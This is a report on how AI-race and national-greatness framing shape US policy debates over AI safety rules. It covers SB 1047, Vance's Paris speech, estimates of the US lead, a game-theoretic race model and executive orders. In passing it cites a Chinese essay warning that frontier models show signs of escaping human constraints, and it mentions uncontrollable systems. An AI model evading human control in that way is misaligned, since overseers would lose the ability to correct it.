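# National-greatness framing of AI and the legitimacy of safety objections in US policy debates

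## What national-greatness framing is and what makes an objection legitimate

National-greatness framing of artificial intelligence (AI) presents American leadership in the technology as a patriotic duty and a measure of the country's standing, beyond its military or economic use. Politicians usually combine it with the AI race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing for AI leadership and one of them will win. Both are now common in Washington. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the country "is in an AI arms race with China". *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, an article in the congressional newspaper Roll Call, called the remark routine. Safety objections are arguments, raised by researchers, officials and members of the public, that an AI system, or the pace or manner of its development,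 risks harm, and that someone should therefore change, test, slow or stop it. The question is what happens to those objections when leadership in AI has become a matter of national honour.

Take a bill from California. In 2024 the state's legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to run safety tests on their powerful models before releasing them. One way to judge such a rule is by its costs and benefits. How many weeks and how much money would the tests take? Which dangerous abilities would they catch that a company's own checks miss, and how bad would it be to miss them? People can disagree about every one of those figures, and better evidence can bring them closer together. The website stopsb1047.com, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz bankrolled, offered another way to judge the bill. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington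 an AI race*, the site urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". (Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, so the outlet is no neutral party, but the quoted words are the campaign's own.)

A full assessment of the bill would count any help it gives China as one drawback among others. But someone who asks only whether the bill helps China would reject even an inexpensive test that caught many problems, if it helped China at all, and the slogan includes no estimate of how much the bill would help.

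### Framing and securitization

The most widely used account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993). A speaker frames an issue by selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable or memorable, to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters identified a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

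The slogan against SB 1047 fits the same scheme. The problem is that China may take the lead, the cause is a testing rule, the unstated judgement is that this would be bad, and the remedy is to defeat the bill. A supporter of the bill would say the problem is that dangerous models may reach the public, the cause is that competing companies have reasons to skimp on tests, the judgement is that this is irresponsible, and the remedy is a law that makes them test.

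Wording of this kind can shift opinion greatly. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 percent when it was described as saving 200 people, and by 22 percent when it was described as letting 400 die. A second example, from survey research, is closer to the case of AI because it concerns a testing rule. A majority backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

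Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. People with firm convictions often ignore the frame. So counting patriotic phrases in speeches cannot show that they affected a decision without separate proof.

Entman's essay is most useful on objections where it discusses the debate before the 1991 Gulf War. American elites argued over whether to go to war soon or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. A critic who proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait "breached the bounds of acceptable discourse". Nobody had to refute this proposal. Reporters did not treat it as news, so few people adopted it, and politicians therefore felt no pressure to consider it.

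Securitization is a stronger process, by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. In their account, as summarized in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an issue begins outside politics and becomes political when governments have to decide about it or spend money on it, under the usual rules and with open debate. It becomes securitized when someone presents it as an urgent threat to survival and so takes it "beyond the established rules of the game". *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the parts of the process: an actor who makes the claim, a thing in need of protection (the "referent object"), a threat to its existence, the extraordinary measures, and an audience that accepts or refuses them. Securitization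 succeeds when the portrayal persuades the audience, whether or not the threat is real.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who applied securitization theory to twenty-five American texts and statements on AI, separate threat-based arguments, which name an adversary and call for urgent action, from risk-based arguments, which describe possible harms and call for precaution. In ordinary politics, people instead trade one good off against another. The campaign against SB 1047 made a threat-based argument, while the bill's sponsors made a risk-based case for testing. Safety advocates can also securitize. A warning that AI endangers all of humanity has the same structure, but what is said to be threatened is larger than a nation. Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization.

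The American AI debate departs from the textbook case of securitization, in which the state gains extra powers. Here, the exceptional measure is often the state's decision not to make a rule.

### Security, economic competition and greatness

Speakers usually mix their reasons for wanting to lead in AI, but each reason is open to different objections. National security arguments concern what an adversary could do with better AI, and arguments about economic competition concern markets, jobs and revenue. National greatness adds pride, destiny and prestige. In 2017, for instance, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that said the country was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, told Transformer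 that Americans have made the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) into "a heroic narrative", and that he sees little of this in Chinese discussion.

In 1945, George Orwell distinguished patriotism from nationalism, a distinction the investor Ian Hogarth applied to machine learning in *AI Nationalism*. Orwell described patriotism as a defensive devotion to a place and a way of life, whereas the nationalist wants "more power and more prestige" for the nation. National-greatness framing appeals to people partly because it draws on both, using the language of duty to one's country while aiming for rank among countries.

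Analysts can check a security claim, at least in principle, by asking which capability is at stake, who would have it, and how soon. Economic claims come with forecasts that later turn out right or wrong. Claims about national standing are harder to check, because being first is itself the benefit. If a safeguard delays an American model by a month, analysts can estimate the lost revenue and perhaps the lost military advantage. But the loss of prestige is close to zero if the country stays ahead and enormous if it does not, and a figure in between makes little sense.

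Pride may also change how people see the objector. Someone who doubts a national destiny can look as if they want the country to fail, whereas someone who disputes an economic forecast looks mistaken at worst. This is a hypothesis, and a plausible argument against it is that a nation can also take pride in careful engineering.

The race narrative also doesn't come with a fixed remedy. Roll Call found Republicans citing it to support lighter regulation and more coal power, and Democrats citing it to support tighter limits on chip exports. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told the paper that the competition is real but that the narrative is "used to unlock" other policies, including federal preemption (federal law overriding state law), which need to be judged on their own merits.

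### Three tests of legitimacy

In this report, an objection is legitimate if decision-makers hear it, answer it on its merits and let it affect the decision.

To be heard, an objection has to reach the people who decide while they are still deciding. Testifying at a hearing counts, and so does submitting a written comment that agency staff read. The advocates of negotiation in 1991 did not meet this condition.

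An objection is answered on its merits when the reply addresses the harm the critic alleges, its likelihood, and the drawbacks of preventing it. A reply about China can meet this standard. For example, an official could explain what a rival could do during a ninety-day test and argue that this outweighs the alleged harm. Saying only that "China will not wait" doesn't address the merits, and neither does pointing out who pays the critic.

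Whether an objection can change the decision is the hardest test to observe, because an objection that could change a decision may still lose. Signs that it can include officials stating what evidence would alter their plans, drafters amending a text, or a company postponing a release. If no conceivable finding would have made a difference, decision-makers heard the objection only as a courtesy.

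An objection can pass one test and fail another. For example, a committee can invite a critic, thank them and carry on as before. A private warning can also change a company's plans even if no official answers it in public.

An objection can pass all three and still be wrong, and officials can dismiss one that is right. Suppose a biologist warns that a new model would help amateurs produce a dangerous pathogen. Officials listen, commission a trial and hold back the release until the results arrive. If the trial finds that amateurs do no better with the model than without it, the objection was legitimate but wrong. Officials might instead dismiss the biologist as a friend of Beijing, only for the warning to prove true later.

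Whether officials treated an objection as legitimate is a separate question from whether the objection is true, so readers who disagree about whether most fears about AI are overblown or understated can still agree on how a government handled a particular critic. A rejection alone doesn't show that officials treated an objection as illegitimate, because they may have weighed it fairly and gone ahead anyway. Even an outright dismissal may have nothing to do with patriotism. The official may dislike all regulation, or the critic may belong to the other party. In the case of SB 1047, an investment firm paid for the website, and the firm's owners might have opposed the bill just as hard if China had no AI industry.

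### The framing's rise from 2016 to 2022

On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. His opening statement, which his office published as *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, already combined the appeals. Cruz listed AI with Henry Ford's assembly line, flight and the internet, cited a forecast that it could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and warned that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and others could affect national security. The aim was for the United States to remain "a global leader throughout the 21st Century".

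Cruz did not set leadership against safety, and nobody at the time seems to have found it strange to combine the two. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that the witnesses, who included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, agreed that the country must not cede the lead and also raised important challenges.

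In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan. Its three stages, as summarized by China Justice Observer (2017), were to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and be generally world-leading by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The influence had also run the other way, so each country could cite the other's ambitions to justify its own. Hogarth records that the Obama White House's 2016 report on AI was widely read and discussed in China. Sixty million people, Hogarth adds, watched live as AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played the Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a match Hogarth calls a "Sputnik Moment" for China.

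Hogarth's June 2018 essay predicted that progress in machine learning would disrupt economies, warfare and science so badly that governments would have to act, and that they would protect national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. Hogarth called this AI nationalism and expected it to speed up AI development. The concept only partly overlaps with national-greatness framing, because most of Hogarth's argument concerns state actions and the material interests behind them. Hogarth also considered nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped AI would become a global public good, but thought a milder "AI Patriotism" was useful for smaller countries in the meantime.

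The essay records an early case of China being used as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". From this Hogarth predicted that the US would not bring antitrust action against Google and Amazon, because Washington would care more about its position against China. He was wrong. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, even though both were among the richest companies in the world and could make the China argument.

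In February 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the language of an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. They considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. The distinction matters because people who believe they are in a race may act accordingly even if their supposed rival is not racing. The paper identifies possible risks but does not measure whether they had occurred. Shortly after the White House launched its American AI Initiative by executive order, CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the "arms race" narrative misread the dangers of AI and added new ones.

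The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to measure how common this language was. Its first study, *Mainframes* (2020), covered more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. *Mainframes* classified each use of the frame as motivation (a call to change something), explanation or critique. Explanation was the most common. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

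The second study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 American news sources. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used keywords to check them for four frames. An article matched the competition frame if a term such as "Sputnik", "arms race" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 | Peak year by share |
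|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was the leading frame, with about as many uses in 2020 as the other three together. But only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent of those on AI, contained any of the four. The true figure may be much higher. When the researchers read a sample of 250 articles to check the search, they found six that it had missed. At that rate, the search would have missed roughly 2,900 articles across the whole collection, nearly as many as it found.

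The figures also measure national-greatness framing only loosely. The competition frame includes rivalry between companies, and about three in ten of its appearances came from three press-release services. The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post. Still, talk of competition peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, before Cruz's hearing and China's plan, so any change after 2017 was probably less in how often the language was used than in who used it and for what purpose.

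By 2021 a federal commission was using the race narrative too. The National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, declared that "we must win the AI competition" in a report that the AI Now Institute calls the epitome of AI nationalism. According to Transformer, the commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips. Until then, people had used the race narrative mainly to justify spending and efforts to hold China back. The US still had few safety rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time, so there was little regulation to invoke the narrative against.

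## The argument from winning the race to avoiding safety rules

After ChatGPT's release, lawmakers began to propose rules for frontier models, and opponents of those rules turned the race narrative against them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls their position the Regulation Sacrifice. It holds that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. Speakers seldom set out the whole argument, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

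1. The United States can turn a lead over China in AI into a lasting advantage.
2. Safety rules would slow American developers enough to endanger that lead.
3. Being first adds more to American security than the safeguards would.
4. China will not hold back if the United States does.

Therefore the United States should avoid safety rules, or at least postpone them until it has won.

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, identifies the premises about lasting leads, slow rules and security. The one about China has to be there too, because if China accepted similar rules, both countries could slow down without changing the distance between them. The conclusion follows only if all four hold. (A rule can still be a bad one if they fail, since it may cost too much for what it prevents.)

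### The case for speed

Announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had also invoked competition with China that January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He wrote that Donald Trump had been right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

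According to Transformer, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* to present AI as a decisive strategic technology, warn that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and call for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy.

The strongest version of the argument is that Congress can correct too little regulation by passing a law later, but the country may never recover from letting an authoritarian government gain a decisive lead. A large lead would also give the US time to stop and test, which it would not have in a close race, so even someone who fears AI itself has a reason to want an American lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators in 2023 that AI could pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two to three years, but still argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

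An AI catastrophe might also be irreversible, so anyone who appeals to reversibility has to compare two permanent losses, which requires estimating how likely each one is.

### Vance in Paris and the burden of proof

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories. He also told the leaders to be suspicious when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, and to check whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent.

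Vance spoke of authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance, but most of his case against regulation concerned growth, small firms' legal bills and free speech. These are ordinary arguments for deregulation that don't depend on a race. On another occasion he made the race argument directly, warning that if America paused, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

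Vance added a caveat near the end of the speech, which RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reproduces. He said that none of this meant that all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters". So he accepted safety concerns as long as they did not distract from the opportunity.

Supporters understood this as shifting the burden of proof. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda with Paris* praised him for rejecting the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a product is safe, in favour of "permissionless innovation", which lets anyone proceed until someone shows harm. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

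Someone has to bear the burden of proof, and American law already puts it on objectors by letting companies release most software without prior approval. The race argument makes that burden much heavier. In an ordinary cost-benefit dispute, both sides have to estimate the costs and benefits. Under the race argument, an objector has to show that a harm is likely, that the rule would prevent it and that the country would keep its lead under the rule. An official who wants to proceed has to show only that the rule would take time, as nearly every rule does.

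The demand for proof also becomes circular when the proposed rule would require testing. Officials ask for proof that a model is dangerous, and the best way to get it is to test the model before release. If they reject the rule because the danger is unproven, objectors can never meet the burden of proof.

### How long a lead lasts

The current evidence on the American lead is indirect because it compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the figures partly measure openness and not just nationality.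 The gap between the countries would be shorter than 93 days if a Chinese company has a closed model better than Kimi, and longer if American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Together, the estimates put the lead at three to ten months.

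Some argue that the United States could make its lead in AI permanent because data centres are expensive, chip exports are controlled, and customers find it troublesome to switch systems. Abiri answers that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private AI investment in 2024, but Chinese developers kept catching up.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson explain that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, which used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct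 more than 16 million exchanges.

Arbel and Tokson admit that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a huge one, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up.

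China lagged the United States in AI by an average of four months through most of 2026, which suggests that American companies keep renewing their lead. That lead has value, but it does not suit a plan to win first and regulate afterwards. If China always stays about four months behind, the United States never reaches a point at which it has won and can begin to regulate.

### How much a safety rule slows development

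Abiri argues that good rules need not slow companies down and can even speed them up. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and gave it deadlines for its reviews, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British scheme that lets financial firms try out products under supervision cut authorization times by 40 percent. Abiri also grants that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

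These comparisons show that design matters, but they do not settle the question for AI. The drug agency's improved review time is still about three times as long as Raschka's figure for the whole American lead. A review that is quick by the standards of medicine could be ruinous when the lead is measured in weeks. So it helps to work out what a particular rule would do.

A rule could give the government access to each frontier model for a fixed period before release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies for up to 30 days, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), and a stricter rule might require 90. In the worst case for such a rule, every day of access delays the release by a day, and the Chinese competitor is not delayed at all.

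| Access period | What is left of a three-month lead (93 days) | What is left of a twelve-month lead (365 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63 days | 335 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 275 days |

A 90-day test would use up only a quarter of a twelve-month lead. It would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, and even a 30-day test would use up about a third. This is a problem for advocates of the race argument. The country has time for the test if its lead is long. If the lead is short, the test takes a larger share of it, but then the lead was never the lasting advantage that made speed so valuable.

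The table also exaggerates the loss. Giving officials access before release need not delay training, because the company can train its next model while officials examine the finished one. Suppose each model takes six months to train and three months to examine. Without a rule, the company releases its fourth model in month 24. With the rule, it releases the fourth in month 27, and the delay stays at three months for every later model. The delays would add up only if the company had to stop training during every examination, in which case the fourth model would arrive in month 36.

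The loss is smaller still if a Chinese developer learns what it needs from the American release, as happened with o1, because a later release also delays that developer's start. After a 90-day access period, a competitor that relied entirely on copying would still be 93 days behind, while one that worked independently would be 3 days behind. The actual gap is presumably somewhere in between.

The government has the model while the public waits, so if the point of leading is military or intelligence advantage, the agencies that would use the model lose little from the delay.

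While it waits, the company still loses revenue from the model that would have helped pay for the next one. It also loses feedback from users, and its engineers have to answer officials' questions. If the examination turns up a serious fault, the repair could take much longer than 90 days, although the rule is meant to delay release in that case.

### Whether speed brings more security than safeguards

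The belief that being first makes a country safer has a respectable history. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a preponderance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied a similar idea to military AI when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. The argument depends on this comparison, but Hegseth asserted it without estimating either risk.

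Abiri takes the opposite view, arguing that deregulation removes the tools that would reduce AI's dangers in each of three periods. In the near term, AI makes disinformation and hacking easier. In the medium term, it may help people build biological weapons, and in the long term, companies may deploy systems that nobody can control.

The case for safety rules during a race with China is stronger for some risks than for others. It is weakest for disinformation, because a foreign intelligence service can download a Chinese model and ignore American labelling rules. It is stronger for biological misuse, because an American model could help an amateur make a pathogen even if the United States were winning the race. The same holds for loss of control. A safeguard against either danger protects Americans whatever China does, and releasing models faster might bring the danger sooner.

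Arbel and Tokson add that a decisive lead could itself be dangerous. A nuclear power that expects a rival to neutralize its weapons might strike first. They also doubt that AI could disarm China, since many of China's nuclear systems are not networked.

Still, this does not show that every safeguard is worth having. A pointless reporting rule that delayed a useful cyber defence would make the country less safe. The premise fails as a general claim, so officials have to weigh each rule.

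### Whether China would hold back

China had already restricted its own AI companies when Sacks wrote that it would "obviously not" do so. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and content reviews before public release. Abiri, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that regulators delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks.

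Advocates of the race argument can reply that these rules exist largely to protect the Communist Party. That is true of the requirement to uphold "core socialist values". Beijing also dropped a plan to license every service in advance, which suggests that it cares about speed. The delays show that China will slow its companies for purposes it values, though these may differ from those of American safety researchers.

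China's statements of November 2026 come closer to that. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, the news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

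A government can publish an essay without changing its policy, and a planned law might not be enacted. China has also long objected to international frameworks that might contain its progress. So the premise is false if it means that China will accept no restraint, and unproven if it means that China would not match an American slowdown. American officials could test the second claim by offering a limit that takes effect only if both sides can verify it. The case for a short access period does not depend on the result, because the United States could keep most of its lead even if China did nothing.

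### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what happens when every competitor, not just the United States, judges racing by its own interests. Their mathematical model has *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions always slow a team down.

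Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s*, and there is a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The reduction also adds a disaster risk of *ε*, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers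 safety because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other cases, one where each team knows its own capability and one where each knows everybody's. With *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
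| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra information raises the risk here, which surprised the authors. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Adding teams usually also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability, capability counts for a lot and enmity is moderate. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

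Part of the model supports advocates of an American lead. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, but only because the leader uses its lead to take precautions. The Regulation Sacrifice recommends preserving the lead instead of using it this way.

Political language could affect the race through enmity. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Taken literally, that makes a rival's victory worse than any AI disaster, which is an enmity of more than 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left outside their model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models something similar and finds that players who see coming second as infinitely bad will race however large the catastrophe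 might be. If national-greatness framing makes defeat feel worse, it would push players toward racing, though neither model tests whether the framing has that effect.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for the real competition. The model has a single finish, equal enmity between all teams, and no government that could impose a rule on them. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it also assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. Another assumption, which Abiri disputes, is that safety slows teams down.

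Later models change some of the results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously. They race when the danger is low, but when it is moderate, either racing or joint slowing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy may also be less helpful than it looked in 2013. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

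### Objections to the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race language, went further in 2025 and called the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He objects that China is not running the race that Americans describe. According to a Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote, China's AI+ Initiative, the main plan for its national strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for artificial general intelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. The fiction is dangerous because American acceleration could make it true by persuading Beijing that it has to race.

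One reply is that there is evidence beyond official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build general AI, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Chinese companies may be spending less because they lack chips and capital. Kimi is also 93 days behind the frontier whatever Beijing intends, and a competitor can overtake without declaring a race. These replies support monitoring Chinese capabilities more than they support the claim that all is lost if China wins the race. That claim depends on what China would do with the lead.

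Arbel and Tokson object to the race metaphor. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint. They argue that the United States could not win in any lasting sense without conquering or permanently disabling China. They also describe a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive investment looks like aggression to the other and prompts more investment. An advocate can answer that a competition without a finish may still be worth leading, as it is in air power. Arbel and Tokson agree that a lead has some value, but they reject the inference that deregulation is therefore necessary, since governments routinely weigh leadership against safety for drugs, cars and chemicals.

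Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the argument on different grounds in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They write that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They dispute these payoffs, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and raises the risk of a disaster that would hit the racer too, so restraint may be in a country's own interest. Their conclusion depends on how large those risks are, which is the same question disputed above.

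### Who promoted the argument, and what they stood to gain

Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp makes the same case, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. Transformer reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from the build-out he recommended.

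Other companies wanted fewer rules. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In its 2025 submission on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including the one on using copyrighted material for training. Andreessen has said that, in private, policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China and start to say that American companies need to succeed.

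His account is evidence that the argument persuades people, though he has an interest in having it believed. None of these interests shows that the argument is wrong. A defence contractor can be right about a military threat, and Wang and Karp may well believe what they say. Vance is suspicious of incumbents who ask for safety rules, but a rule that helps a large company may also prevent a disaster. An interest does justify closer checking, especially of claims that only the interested party can verify, such as how many weeks a test would take.

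Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip exports, but each presents its policy as the way to stay ahead of China. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on the chips those developers can buy.

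## Executive orders and action plans that treat safety rules as barriers

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that federal agencies must carry out as far as the law allows, unlike speeches and advertisements about an AI race, which bind no one. Donald Trump and Joe Biden signed three main orders on AI policy between 2019 and January 2025, and Trump's White House added an action plan in July 2025. All four contain promises of American leadership, but they differ on what officials should treat as a barrier to it and on who has to defend a rule.

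| Text | Stated purpose | What counts as a barrier | Safety duties | Who must justify what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (Trump, February 2019) | Keep American leadership in AI, for the economy, security and American values | Obstacles to "safe testing and deployment" and to the use of federal data | None for companies | Regulators must show that their plans fit White House guidance |
| Order 14110 (Biden, October 2023) | Gain AI's benefits by reducing its risks, and lead in safeguards too | Collusion, and dominant firms' use of chips, computing power and data against competitors | Creates a duty to report on the most powerful models | Companies must disclose test results, but need not prove a model safe |
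| Order 14179 (Trump, January 2025) | "Sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | Existing AI policies, chiefly Biden's | Creates none; agencies must undo actions under 14110 that hinder dominance | Measures taken under 14110 must be compatible with dominance |
| AI Action Plan (Trump, July 2025) | Win a race for global dominance | "Red tape and onerous regulation", federal or state | Recommends government testing and research, and DNA screening by federally funded institutions | Agencies must look for rules that hinder AI; states with strict laws risk losing money |

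### Leadership that included safeguards

Trump's executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called continued leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to the economy and national security, and told agencies to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies". Because the order specifies "safe" deployment, a ban on deploying a dangerous system would not count as a barrier. The order is less clear about federal data. It required officials to identify "any barriers to, or requirements associated with, increased access", and the list of things to look for included privacy protections and safety concerns. The order did not say which of these were barriers and which were requirements, so an official could have put a privacy rule under either heading.

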